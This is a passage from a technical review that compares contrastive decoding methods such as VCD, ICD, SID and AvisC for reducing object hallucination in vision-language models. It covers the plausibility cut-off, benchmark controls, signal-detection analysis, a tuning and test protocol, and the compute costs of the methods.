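| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
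| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

ICD's adjustments are small but reliable. They favoured the present object by only 0.39 points on average, too little to correct many wrong answers, and tripling them gained about 115 correct answers out of 2,000. SID makes larger adjustments, but they favour the absent object on a quarter of the questions. It lost accuracy at alpha = 3 but stayed well above ordinary decoding. VCD, which favours the absent object more often than not, lost another 5.9 points of accuracy. On POPE, VCD moved 96.5 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's false yes answers further towards yes, and Bendre and colleagues point out that a larger alpha only magnifies such a shift.

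CONCOR compares only two values on one model, so the best alpha for each method may lie between or outside them. *SHIELD* (2025), a contrastive method aimed at errors in the vision encoder, tested four values on captions. The share of captions with a hallucinated object was 41.6 per cent at alpha = 1, 40.2 at 1.5, 36.6 at 2 and 38.4 at 2.5. For VCD, by contrast, Huo and colleagues found that POPE accuracy fell as alpha increased, so the best value does not carry over from one method to another.

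Raising alpha can also make the model sample unlikely answers less often, regardless of the picture. If the distorted run scores two answers equally, the subtraction multiplies the gap between their clean scores by 1 + alpha. An answer with a clean probability of 8.8 per cent then drops to 0.9 per cent at alpha = 1 and to less than 0.01 per cent at alpha = 3, whether it is right or wrong. A sampled score may therefore rise with alpha only because the model draws fewer unlikely answers. This may explain some of the gains of ICD and AvisC in the table, which were obtained with sampling.

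### Why the subtraction needs a cut-off

Take the photograph of the dog again, with the noise that brought "frisbee" to the top, and add a token that makes no sense in the caption:

| Token | Clean logit | Distorted logit | Final, alpha = 0.5 | Final, alpha = 1 | Final, alpha = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (present) | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| frisbee (absent) | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.95 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
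| parliament (absurd) | −1.0 | −8.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 20.0 |

Like "carburettor" in the first dog example, "parliament" ranks first at alpha = 1 only because its score in the distorted pass is so low. Raising alpha makes this problem worse. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and a large accidental drop in the score of just one of them is enough to cause this error.

The cut-off removes nonsense but does little about plausible mistakes. With beta = 0.1, it excludes "parliament" at any alpha, but "frisbee" stays and scores highest. Excluding "frisbee" would take a beta above 0.67, which would also remove most alternatives everywhere else.

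Huo and colleagues removed the cut-off from VCD, ICD and SID, and ran tests on captions, MME and POPE. All these results come from sampling with LLaVA-1.5. Lower CHAIR_s scores are better.

| Method | POPE random | POPE adversarial | CHAIR_s | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84.9 | 78.7 | 51.3 | 1,471.5 |
| VCD | 87.7 | 80.9 | 48.0 | 1,481.9 |
| VCD without cut-off | 83.3 | 76.2 | 51.9 | 1,457.1 |
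| ICD | 86.9 | 79.1 | 48.7 | 1,479.7 |
| ICD without cut-off | 82.7 | 75.4 | 52.2 | 1,448.5 |
| SID | 88.8 | 82.6 | 45.0 | 1,487.3 |
| SID without cut-off | 87.2 | 82.2 | 46.5 | 1,484.6 |

Without the cut-off, VCD and ICD do worse than ordinary sampling in all four columns. SID still does better in all four, which is good evidence that its subtraction helps independently of the cut-off.

Huo and colleagues also remark that the cut-off has no effect on greedy decoding. This is true of ordinary greedy decoding, because the most likely token always passes the cut-off. After a subtraction, however, the cut-off can change the result. Without it, greedy decoding would have chosen "parliament".

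### How the cut-off makes sampling greedy

When a question has few possible answers, the cut-off can remove all but one of them. In the mobile phone example from Yin and colleagues, "no" had a probability of 91.2 per cent and "yes" 8.8 per cent. With beta = 0.1, a token needs at least 9.12 per cent to be kept, so "yes" is narrowly excluded and sampling can only draw "no".

The general threshold for two answers follows directly. If the less likely answer has probability p, the other has 1 − p, and the less likely one stays only if

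p ≥ beta × (1 − p), which means p ≥ beta / (1 + beta)

| Beta | Smallest probability at which the second answer stays | Largest clean lead that a subtraction can overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 3.0 points |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 2.3 points |
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 1.6 points |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 0.7 points |
| 1 | 50% | none |

When the model's top answer is wrong, the cut-off also removes the right answer, which sampling would have drawn 8.8 per cent of the time. The cut-off raises accuracy overall only because a model that strongly favours one answer is usually right.

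The last column shows how beta limits the effect of alpha. The contrast cannot bring back a token that the cut-off has removed, so it cannot reverse a lead of more than ln(1/beta) points, whether the leading answer is right or wrong. Bendre and colleagues measured a median lead of 3.16 points for yes over no on the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered with yes. At beta = 0.1, more than half of those answers therefore cannot change to no at any alpha. Raising alpha and beta together may strengthen the contrast while blocking most of its effect.

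### The cut-off used alone

If the cut-off makes sampling more accurate by itself, a fair test has to run it without any subtraction. Yin and colleagues did this on the three image collections in POPE. These are the accuracies for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, in per cent, with their greedy results for comparison:

| Question set | Sampling | Sampling with cut-off alone | Sampling with VCD | Greedy |
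|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO random | 83.6 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| MSCOCO popular | 82.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| MSCOCO adversarial | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 83.6 |
| A-OKVQA random | 84.6 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 88.6 |
| A-OKVQA popular | 80.3 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| A-OKVQA adversarial | 74.8 | 76.1 | 74.8 | 78.8 |
| GQA random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| GQA popular | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
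| GQA adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 80.9 |

The cut-off alone beats sampling on all nine sets and beats the full VCD method on four of them. It closes only part of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding, because it still chooses at random between tokens with similar probabilities. Greedy decoding matches or beats sampled VCD on every set except MSCOCO random.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the cut-off accounts for nearly all of the gains. That is too strong for MSCOCO random, where it accounts for 1.8 of VCD's 4.2 points, though a general shift towards answering yes may explain much of the rest. They also put the gain from the cut-off on GQA at about 2.5 per cent, but their scores for three models show gains of 1.2 to 1.6 points. A result from Huo and colleagues also suggests that the cut-off is not the only source of the gains. When they lowered alpha to 0.1, VCD fell almost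 to the level of ordinary sampling. If the cut-off stayed at its usual value and supplied the whole gain, most of that gain should have remained.

On all six MSCOCO and A-OKVQA sets, ICD's accuracy, F1 and share of "yes" answers match those of the cut-off alone to the last printed digit. Either the subtraction changed almost nothing on this model, or one method's rows were copied from the other's.

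The evidence against the subtraction is stronger on benchmarks other than POPE. With sampling, the cut-off alone raised LLaVA-1.5's MME perception score from 1,282.1 to 1,392.4, while VCD reached 1,361.7 and SID 1,364.6. The cut-off alone lowered CHAIR_s from 23.2 to 22.4, while VCD and SID raised it to 25.8 and 25.2. On the NoCaps captions, it scored 83.1, compared with 80.9 for VCD and 81.2 for SID. Both methods include a cut-off, so the subtraction seems to have removed some of the cut-off's benefit on these tests.

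### Captions on newer models

Bendre and colleagues extended the comparison to two newer open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Each model described 500 MSCOCO pictures in up to 1,024 tokens. Every column except the last uses sampling. When the cut-off is used alone, beta is 0.1.

| Model and measure | Ordinary sampling | VCD, beta = 0.1 | VCD, beta = 0.2 | SID, beta = 0.1 | SID, beta = 0.2 | Cut-off alone | Greedy |
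|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_s | 57.4 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 51.5 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_i | 17.3 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 16.3 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, CHAIR_s | 31.2 | 28.8 | 25.1 | 29.6 | 27.8 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, CHAIR_i | 10.4 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| InternVL3, CHAIR_s | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| InternVL3, CHAIR_i | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 8.1 |

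Greedy decoding scores best on all three models, with half as many passes. On the two newer models, the cut-off alone scores within a point of greedy decoding, and adding a subtraction makes the captions clearly worse. On the older LLaVA-1.5, SID beats the cut-off alone, so the subtraction seems to improve sampling there.

These figures do not show whether a contrast can improve greedy captions, because every contrastive result among them comes from sampling. Huo and colleagues tested contrasts with greedy decoding on LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. Greedy decoding alone produced a hallucinated object in 42.9 per cent of captions, compared with 41.1 per cent for greedy VCD and 38.1 per cent for greedy SID. Yin and colleagues found the opposite on LLaVA-1.5, so the question remains open. Either way, greedy decoding is the first thing to try for an operator who now samples captions.

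It is less clear that the cut-off helps captions by imitating greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues measured the overlap between two answers as the fraction of their combined distinct tokens that appear in both. With LLaVA-1.5, sampled answers to 60 open questions had an overlap with the greedy answers of 0.34 without a cut-off, 0.41 at beta = 0.1 and 0.97 at beta = 1. They note that at 0.1 the answers are already closer to greedy decoding than to ordinary sampling, but this was also true with no cut-off. So at its usual setting the cut-off leaves most of the variety in long answers. It probably helps by removing very unlikely words, any one of which can lead to further errors in the caption.

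When another language model graded answers to the same open questions, the cut-off alone raised LLaVA-1.5's score only from 56.1 to 56.7, while greedy decoding scored 62.1. For Qwen2.5-VL, the cut-off alone raised the score from 73.9 to 80.6, and greedy decoding scored 83.6.

### Choosing beta

Some evidence supports the usual beta of 0.1. Wan and colleagues varied beta from 0 to 0.5 for their own method and got the best results at 0.1 and worse results without the cut-off. In Huo and colleagues' tests, VCD depended on a large beta, while SID was much less sensitive to it. *SHIELD* found little effect between 0.20 and 0.35, where CHAIR_s stayed between 36.2 and 38.0, and concludes that the cut-off plays a limited role in reducing hallucination. But even a beta of 0.20 removes any token less than a fifth as likely as the most likely one. Most of the benefit may come at lower values, which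 *SHIELD* did not test.

Im, Ali and Gupta (2025), in *Self-Aug*, object to any fixed beta. They argue that when the model is unsure, the right token may have a low score, and a cut-off based only on the leader can discard it. Their method instead computes beta afresh for every token from the entropy H of the clean probabilities:

beta = 1 / (1 + e^(c × H))

where c is a positive constant. Beta is close to 0.5 when the model is certain and falls towards zero as the probabilities spread out. With c = 1, chosen here for illustration, 16 equally likely tokens have an entropy of 4 bits and give a beta of about 0.02. For the mobile phone question, beta would be 0.39.

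The lenient half of this rule makes sense for captions, where several words may fit. The ordinary cut-off also adapts to some extent, since with beta = 0.1 it falls to 1 per cent when the most likely token has a probability of 10 per cent. On yes-or-no questions, the new rule brings sampling closer to greedy decoding than beta = 0.1 does. With c = 1, it removes the second answer if its probability is below about 24 per cent. The mobile phone question shows that the candidates can collapse to a single token even when beta is below 1, contrary to what Im and colleagues say. They measure their average gains against ordinary sampling, so part of any improvement on POPE may come from removing the less likely answer.

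The effect of beta can also change unnoticed if software applies the cut-off and the temperature in a different order. Bendre and colleagues apply the cut-off before dividing all logits by the temperature, which controls how random sampling is. If a program applies a temperature of 0.5 first, every gap between logits doubles, and beta = 0.1 removes as many tokens as 0.32 would in the original order.

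### A tuning procedure

A developer needs labelled examples from the intended task and should set some aside for a final test. Otherwise, the best of twenty combinations of the two settings will look good partly by luck. All questions about one picture should go in the same set, because the model's answers to them tend to be right or wrong together.

The baseline is ordinary greedy decoding with the same prompt and length limit. If the service needs varied answers, the comparison should also include sampling with the cut-off alone. This is the alpha = 0 case, which needs no distorted pass, and several text-generation programs already offer it as min-p sampling.

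For answers of one word or one letter, each pass needs to run only once per question. Neither setting affects the logits at the first answer token, so a script can store them and calculate the result of every combination. The developer can hold beta at 0.1 and try alpha at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, always taking the highest-scoring token to avoid sampling noise, then fix alpha and vary beta from 0 to 1. If accuracy collapses at beta = 0, the subtraction is promoting implausible tokens, and a different distortion may be a better remedy than a stricter cut-off. If accuracy keeps rising up to beta = 1, ordinary greedy decoding is best and the second pass only lowers accuracy.

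Captions take more work, because changing one word alters everything after it, so each combination of settings needs a new run. Testing a few settings on the same pictures is enough to start. Caption length and the number of correctly named objects should be recorded along with the hallucinations.

At each setting, the developer should count how many answers the method breaks and how many it repairs, relative to the greedy baseline. In the CONCOR test at alpha = 1, VCD broke 100 and repaired 62. If breaking and repairing were equally likely, a difference of about 13 would be typical for 162 changed answers, so the difference of 38 is a real loss. With 200 questions instead of 2,000, the counts would be about 10 and 6, a difference that could easily be chance. If a new error does more harm than an old one left uncorrected, the developer can count each broken answer twice. Among settings that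 do equally well, the smallest alpha is the safest choice, because the adjustment may favor wrong answers on questions unlike the tuning examples.

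## Testing whether a reported gain is real

A method can raise a benchmark score without making the model better at identifying what is in the picture. Greedy decoding does this by removing the random errors of sampling, and the cut-off on low-probability tokens has a similar effect when the model samples. On yes-or-no questions, if a model answers yes too rarely, a method can also raise its accuracy by making it answer yes more often, even though it then hallucinates more objects.

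### More yes answers and more hallucinations

Half of the objects in POPE's questions are present, so a perfect model answers yes half the time. Yin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding answered yes to only 39.2 per cent of the random MSCOCO questions. VCD raised this share to 46.4 per cent, and accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent. On the adversarial GQA questions, the model already answered yes 54.0 per cent of the time with greedy decoding. VCD raised this share to 63.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent.

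Because present and absent objects are equally common, these figures also give the share of each that gets a yes:

yes to present objects = accuracy + share of yes answers − 0.5

yes to absent objects = share of yes answers − accuracy + 0.5

The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to the published results. All figures are percentages.

| Questions and method | Accuracy | Yes answers | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects |
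|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO random, greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| MSCOCO random, VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| MSCOCO random, close calls flipped to yes | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.8 | 4.6 |
| GQA adversarial, greedy | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |
| GQA adversarial, close calls flipped to yes | 76.4 | 65.9 | 92.3 | 39.5 |

On the MSCOCO questions, VCD nearly quadrupled the rate of hallucinated objects. Accuracy rose anyway, because the model also found many objects it had missed.

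The shift comes from the distorted pass. Given only the noisy pictures, the model answered yes to just 28.2 per cent of the same questions, so subtracting that pass pushes the answer towards yes. Yin and colleagues argue that noise makes a model overlook things rather than hallucinate. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a clean picture, then three, two and none as the noise increased, and decoding with VCD still gave the wrong answer of four.

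To see how much a shift towards yes could achieve alone, Yin and colleagues tried two controls that need no distorted pass. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by less than a fixed amount, tau. These are the gains over greedy decoding on the random MSCOCO questions, in percentage points:

| Model | VCD | Added prompt | Close calls flipped |
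|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen-VL, 7B | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Flipping close calls scored higher than VCD on all three models, and the prompt scored higher than VCD on the larger LLaVA. On the smaller LLaVA, VCD looks like a less effective way of flipping close calls, although similar scores don't prove that it works in the same way. Flipping close calls directly found nearly as many present objects as VCD and produced far fewer false "yes" answers.

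LLaVA-1.5 answers yes too rarely on most of POPE, but many models answer yes too often. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) describes this yes-bias across many kinds of binary tasks. The same shift in how often a model answers yes can therefore help one model and harm another.

Errors in POPE's labels also favour a shift towards answering "yes". Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people recheck all 500 pictures. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3 per cent were wrong, for example because the "motorcycle" was a scooter, and another 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. Of the "no" labels, only 1.7 per cent were wrong and 4.3 per cent ambiguous. A model that correctly answers "no" when asked about the motorcycle is therefore marked wrong, and it would gain a point by incorrectly answering "yes".

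The corrected labels changed the ranking of models. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered yes to 54 per cent of the original questions, fell from first to tenth place by F1. Neuhaus and Hein did not test decoding methods, so it is unclear how much of VCD's gain depends on bad labels.

### Reading the answer layer by layer

Bendre and colleagues looked for the effect of the contrast inside the model. They used the logit lens, which feeds the internal state after each layer directly into the model's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. This gives provisional logits for "yes" and "no" at every layer. They subtracted the "no" logit from the "yes" logit in both the clean and distorted passes. The difference between the two results is how far the contrast would move the answer at that layer.

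Under greedy decoding on all 9,000 MSCOCO questions in POPE, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to 3,453 questions about present objects and 257 about absent ones.

The classifier mentioned earlier could detect from layer 8 whether the object was present, and another could detect a false yes from layer 12. VCD's adjustment to the false yeses averaged only 0.19 points up to layer 12. It peaked at 17.88 points in layer 19, and later layers reversed most of it. The remaining 3.32 points pushed the false answers further towards yes.

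Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that a late adjustment could still be a good one. Their stronger evidence is that when a false yes was randomly paired with a correct one, VCD pushed the false yes further towards no in 52.3 per cent of pairs (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 55), close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

This is probably because the distorted pass still contains much of the same information as the undistorted pass. Subtracting one from the other cancels whatever they share. In VCD's noisy pass, a classifier could rank a present object above an absent one 78 per cent of the time. In ICD's, which leaves the picture intact, it could do so 94 per cent of the time.

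A result close to chance could also mean that the test isn't sensitive enough, so Bendre and colleagues checked this. They built an artificial adjustment that used a classifier's estimate of whether the object was present to push likely hallucinations towards "no". The test gave it a separation of about 0.89. They then mixed small amounts of a selective adjustment into VCD's own. The test detected it from 0.15 points upwards, while VCD's adjustments averaged 3.64 points in size, so the test would have detected a selective effect much smaller than VCD's total effect.

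The layer analysis covers one model and one benchmark, and it does not include captions. It is also limited to yes answers, although in about 1,050 of its 1,300 errors the model missed an object that was present. The conclusion that no method separates hallucinations from correct answers is too strong, because SID's separation of 0.691 is well above chance. SID's adjustments contain some useful information, even though they shift most incorrect yes answers in the wrong direction.

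### A constant and random noise as controls

On a yes-or-no question, the contrast adds one number to the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". If this number reflects the picture, replacing it with the same constant for every question should lower accuracy. Bendre and colleagues tried constants from −6 to 6 on the same 9,000 questions. The best constant, 0.84, gave 86.86 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.49 for greedy decoding, 85.04 for VCD and 85.89 for SID. With this constant, the model answers yes whenever "yes" has at least 30 per cent of the two answers' combined probability.

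If "yes" and "no" share all the probability, changing "no" to "yes" whenever "no" leads by less than tau in probability is equivalent to adding ln((1 + tau) / (1 − tau)) to the log-odds of "yes". Adding a constant of 0.84 corresponds to a tau of about 0.40.

Bendre and colleagues also replaced each method's adjustments with their average, which keeps the general shift but removes the differences between questions. Accuracy rose from 85.04 to 86.48 per cent for VCD and from 85.89 to 86.43 for SID, but fell slightly for ICD, from 85.04 to 84.93. Varying VCD's adjustments from question to question therefore lowered its accuracy on this benchmark.

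The best constant was chosen and scored on the same 9,000 questions, but fitting a single number to that many questions leaves little room for overfitting. A bigger problem is that the contrastive methods had no tuned constant. SID might beat 86.86 per cent with one, because its threshold may be badly placed even where its adjustments help. A fairer comparison would tune a constant for both greedy decoding and the contrastive method.

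In a captioning test, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrastive adjustment with random numbers of the same mean and spread and kept the cut-off in place. With sampling on LLaVA-1.5, VCD had a CHAIR_s (lower is better) of 57.2, and its random substitute had 51.4. SID scored 51.8 and its substitute 51.5. The random substitutes did clearly better than VCD and no worse than SID.

The paper does not make clear whether each token got its own random number at each step. If all tokens shared one, it would cancel when the probabilities are computed, and the control would be equivalent to using the cut-off alone. Either way, the noise contains no information about the picture, so the comparison still counts against VCD.

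### Evidence that some methods help

The same study contains evidence in SID's favour. Bendre and colleagues recorded the adjustments to object names among the ten likeliest tokens at each step of a caption. They expected a good method to raise real objects and lower hallucinated ones, and found this pattern clearly only for SID on LLaVA-1.5. But the method only has to raise real objects by more than hallucinated ones. SID's average adjustments do so on all three models:

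| Model | SID, real objects | SID, hallucinated objects | VCD, real objects | VCD, hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.505 | −0.193 | 0.061 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.565 | 0.225 | −0.327 | −0.250 |
| InternVL3 | 1.084 | 0.428 | −0.027 | −0.018 |

These averages pool many steps and pictures, so the real and hallucinated objects were often not candidates for the same position. They suggest that SID's contrast can distinguish the two, which VCD's hardly does. However, SID's captions were still worse than greedy ones on all three models.

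In addition to their multiple-choice test, Chen and colleagues ran a yes-or-no test on the 9,000 MSCOCO questions in POPE. AvisC increased the share of yes answers for objects that were present and reduced it for objects that were absent. A general shift towards yes or no cannot explain both changes, because it would move both shares in the same direction.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two effects. It treats an answer as a comparison between the strength of the evidence and a threshold. If H is the share of present objects that get a yes and F is the share of absent ones that do, then

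d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the model distinguishes present from absent objects. The threshold is given by c, and a negative c means a bias towards answering yes. With a balanced threshold, a d′ of 1 corresponds to 69 per cent accuracy and a d′ of 2 to 84 per cent. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses the same formulas for questions about whether two photographs show the same animal.

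Chen and colleagues published the first three columns of figures below. The d′ and c values are this report's own calculation from their rates.

| Method | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% | 2.05 | 0.37 |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% | 1.99 | 0.27 |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% | 2.08 | 0.43 |
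| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 2.13 | 0.28 |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% | 2.18 | 0.38 |

VCD finds more objects only because it lowers the threshold for answering yes, and its sensitivity (d′) falls slightly. ICD raises the threshold and may distinguish present from absent objects slightly better, although its accuracy is lower. Chen and colleagues treat SID's gain as a shift towards yes, but the calculation suggests that SID also improves discrimination slightly. AvisC has the highest d′ and barely changes the threshold.

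These differences are small. Chance alone would typically move each d′ by about 0.04, because the three POPE sets repeat the same questions about present objects. In practice, changing the threshold also moves d′ somewhat. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of text judgements by language models, manipulations meant to change only the response bias moved d′ by 0.10 on average. Similarly, in the figures from Yin and colleagues, flipping close calls lowers d′ from 2.75 to 2.67, while VCD lowers it to 2.46. AvisC's gain of 0.13 is the most convincing in the table because its threshold hardly moved.

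Sampling is a more serious problem, since random draws add errors that lower d′. Bendre and colleagues' greedy results on the same model and questions give a d′ of about 2.31 for ordinary decoding, 2.08 for VCD, 2.32 for ICD and 2.23 for SID, so SID loses its advantage. Ordinary greedy decoding also has a higher d′ than every sampled method in the table, including AvisC. Whether AvisC would improve on greedy answers is still unknown.

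Shin (2026), in *BTS*, found a small gain over a greedy baseline. Shin removed the picture from the distorted pass and tested LLaVA-1.5 on 2,400 adversarial POPE questions. Accuracy rose from 83.6 to 84.5 per cent, with 38 wrong answers repaired and 16 correct ones broken. False yeses fell from 141 to 125 and missed objects from 253 to 247, so the gain was more than a shift toward one answer. Using a noisy picture instead of removing it lowered accuracy to 80.7 per cent, with 52 answers repaired and 121 broken. Shin tuned the strength only for the version without the picture, so the comparison between the two distortions is not quite fair.

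Even the genuine gain needn't mean that the model sees more. Without a picture, the distorted pass has only the question to go on, so its lead for "yes" is the same for every photograph. If that lead is b, the final answer is yes when

clean lead > alpha / (1 + alpha) × b

as long as both answers pass the cut-off. The method thus sets a separate threshold for each object name. If the model tends to say yes to "chair" whatever the picture shows, it now needs stronger evidence for a chair. This can correct real errors and raise d′ across a mixed set of questions, although it adds no visual information. A fixed constant for each object name would be the right control.

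Shin's gain also depends on the model. On LLaVA-NeXT, all 69 changed answers went from no to yes, so the model missed fewer objects but hallucinated more. This again looks like a shifted threshold for answering yes.

### Why the three kinds of test disagree

Suppose the clean pass prefers "yes" by 2.0 points for a dog that is in the image and "no" by 0.5 points for a frisbee that isn't. A method that adds 1.0 point to "yes" for both objects makes the model hallucinate the frisbee on a yes-or-no question. In a forced choice, the dog still leads by 2.5 points because both objects gained the same amount. Forced choice therefore tests whether a method ranks objects correctly, while a yes-or-no question also tests where it puts the threshold.

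A gain on forced-choice questions may not carry over to yes-or-no questions. In the forced-choice part of CONCOR, ICD usually favoured the object that was present, but its yes-or-no accuracy fell slightly because it made the model more reluctant to say yes. The two formats also compare different answer tokens, letters in one and "yes" and "no" in the other, so even the ranking of objects may differ between them.

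Captioning adds other difficulties. The model has to mention the object unprompted, whereas the questions name it in both passes. The method also changes the words before the object, which may be why AvisC did well in both question formats but produced more descriptions with hallucinations.

Shin's method, which contrasts the model's output with its output when the picture is removed, also failed on captions. It cut their average length from 83.6 to 69.8 words, which should leave less room for error, yet CHAIR_i rose from 25.7 to 28.2 per cent. A gain on POPE is therefore weak evidence that a method will help a captioning service, though a method that scores poorly on captions may still help with yes-or-no questions.

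### A test protocol

Evaluation should start with the controls that take little compute, since a method that fails them needs no further testing. All comparisons should use the same pictures, prompts and length limits.

1. Run greedy decoding with and without the contrast. If the gain appears only under sampling, the method mainly removes random errors. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) includes this control for its own decoding method and reports that the gains persist.

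2. If the service needs sampling, run it with the cut-off alone. If that matches the full method, the second pass is unnecessary. If the full method does better, the subtraction changes something useful, but the gain could still be a shift towards yes.

3. On yes-or-no questions, find the best constant on separate tuning questions, once for greedy decoding and once for the contrastive method. If greedy decoding with its constant does as well, the method only moves the threshold. For a distorted pass without a picture, also try one constant per object name. A contrast that still wins probably uses something specific to the picture.

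4. Replace the adjustments with random noise of the same mean and spread, drawn separately for every token, and keep the cut-off. Repeat this with several random seeds. If noise does as well, the particular values of the adjustment don't matter. If noise does worse, they contain useful information, though possibly about language habits and not the picture.

5. Report the share of yes answers for present and absent objects separately, and calculate d′ and c. More yeses for both kinds of object with a steady d′ indicate a lower threshold. More for present objects and fewer for absent ones indicate better discrimination. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports a "yes-ratio gap" beside accuracy, which is helpful, but a constant can close such a gap without improving discrimination.

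6. Count the answers that the method breaks and repairs. McNemar's test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both were equally likely. For Shin's 38 repaired and 16 broken answers it is 0.004, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Shin's result on the popular set, 29 repaired and 14 broken, no longer counts as significant after correction for testing three sets. Many breaks and repairs with little net gain mean that the method mostly exchanges one error for another.

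7. For captions, report the length and the share of real objects mentioned. Hallucinations become more frequent as captions grow, as *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) also found. The method in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reduced hallucinations but cut captions from 61.1 to 29.6 words and recall from 0.78 to 0.70. A token limit does not solve this, because one method may still stop earlier. Cutting both captions of each picture to the length of the shorter one is a better check. If the gain disappears, the method mainly made the model write less. A careful prompt is another useful control: in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026), prompting alone lowered InstructBLIP's CHAIR_s from 59.1 to 45.1.

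8. Repeat the test on a current model with open weights. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and even Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 date from 2025. If the gain disappears, the method may only repair a weakness of older models. POPE alone is a poor test here, because many of the models that Neuhaus and Hein tested already exceeded 90 per cent on both present and absent objects. Corrected labels and harder questions leave more room to detect a difference.

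9. Give the baseline the same computing time. It could be a larger model, or the same model with its clean logits averaged over the original picture and a slightly cropped copy. If this does as well, the extra computation explains the gain and the subtraction is unnecessary. If the contrast still wins on the intended task, that is a good reason to pay for the second pass.

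## Cheaper ways to obtain or replace the contrast

Methods can avoid a complete second run for every token by shortening the distorted pass, skipping it when the model's confidence in the next token appears high, or deriving the second set of scores from the ordinary run. The fastest adds 7 per cent to answer time, while VCD doubles it. But most of these methods add their own settings, and part of their reported gains, like VCD's, comes from less random sampling and a change in how often the model answers yes.

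### SID: a second run on a tenth of the picture

SID removes most of the picture from the weakened run after a few layers. With LLaVA-1.5, one step works like this:

1. The first three layers process the whole input, with all 576 image tokens.
2. The program looks up how much attention the latest token pays to each image token, averaged over the layer's attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own weights).
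3. It keeps the 10 per cent of image tokens with the lowest averages, about 58, and drops the rest.
4. The other 29 layers process only these tokens and the text.
5. The program subtracts the resulting logits from the clean ones, with the same alpha and plausibility cut-off as VCD.

Dropping 518 tokens so early cuts the arithmetic to about a quarter of that in a full pass. On the adversarial POPE questions, Huo and colleagues measured 668 seconds for SID, against 494 for ordinary decoding and 904 for VCD. SID's weakened run added 174 seconds and 94 MB of peak memory, compared with 410 seconds and 1,080 MB for VCD's. Keeping 40 per cent of the image tokens took 704 seconds and hardly changed the accuracy.

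Captions should benefit much less, because a single user's waiting time for a caption depends mainly on fetching the parameters, which a shorter input doesn't reduce. SID also reselects its image tokens for every word. When the selection changes, the keys and values stored in the deeper layers no longer match it, so the program has to recompute them or accept an approximation.

Even the saving on short answers depends on the software. In *CHASD*, Huang, Zhang and Luo (2026) timed SID on the same kind of questions. It took 1,221 seconds, compared with 1,073 for VCD and 564 for ordinary decoding, and needed 2.3 GB of extra memory. A likely reason is that SID needs the attention weights, which fast attention routines never store. Storing the weights of all 32 layers for one run over 630 tokens takes about 0.8 GB. SID needs only one layer's weights, so a careful implementation could avoid most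 of this.

Huo and colleagues choose by hand the layer after which they prune and the share of image tokens they keep. They prune after layer 3 in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Shikra, but after layer 5 in InstructBLIP, where keeping 10 per cent of the 32 image tokens leaves only three. If the pruning comes too late, the text tokens already carry information from the image, and the weakened run resembles the clean one. Pruning inside the vision encoder didn't reliably help, because the encoder's attention doesn't depend on the question. They suggest training a small network to choose both settings, but the method would then lose the advantage of needing no training.

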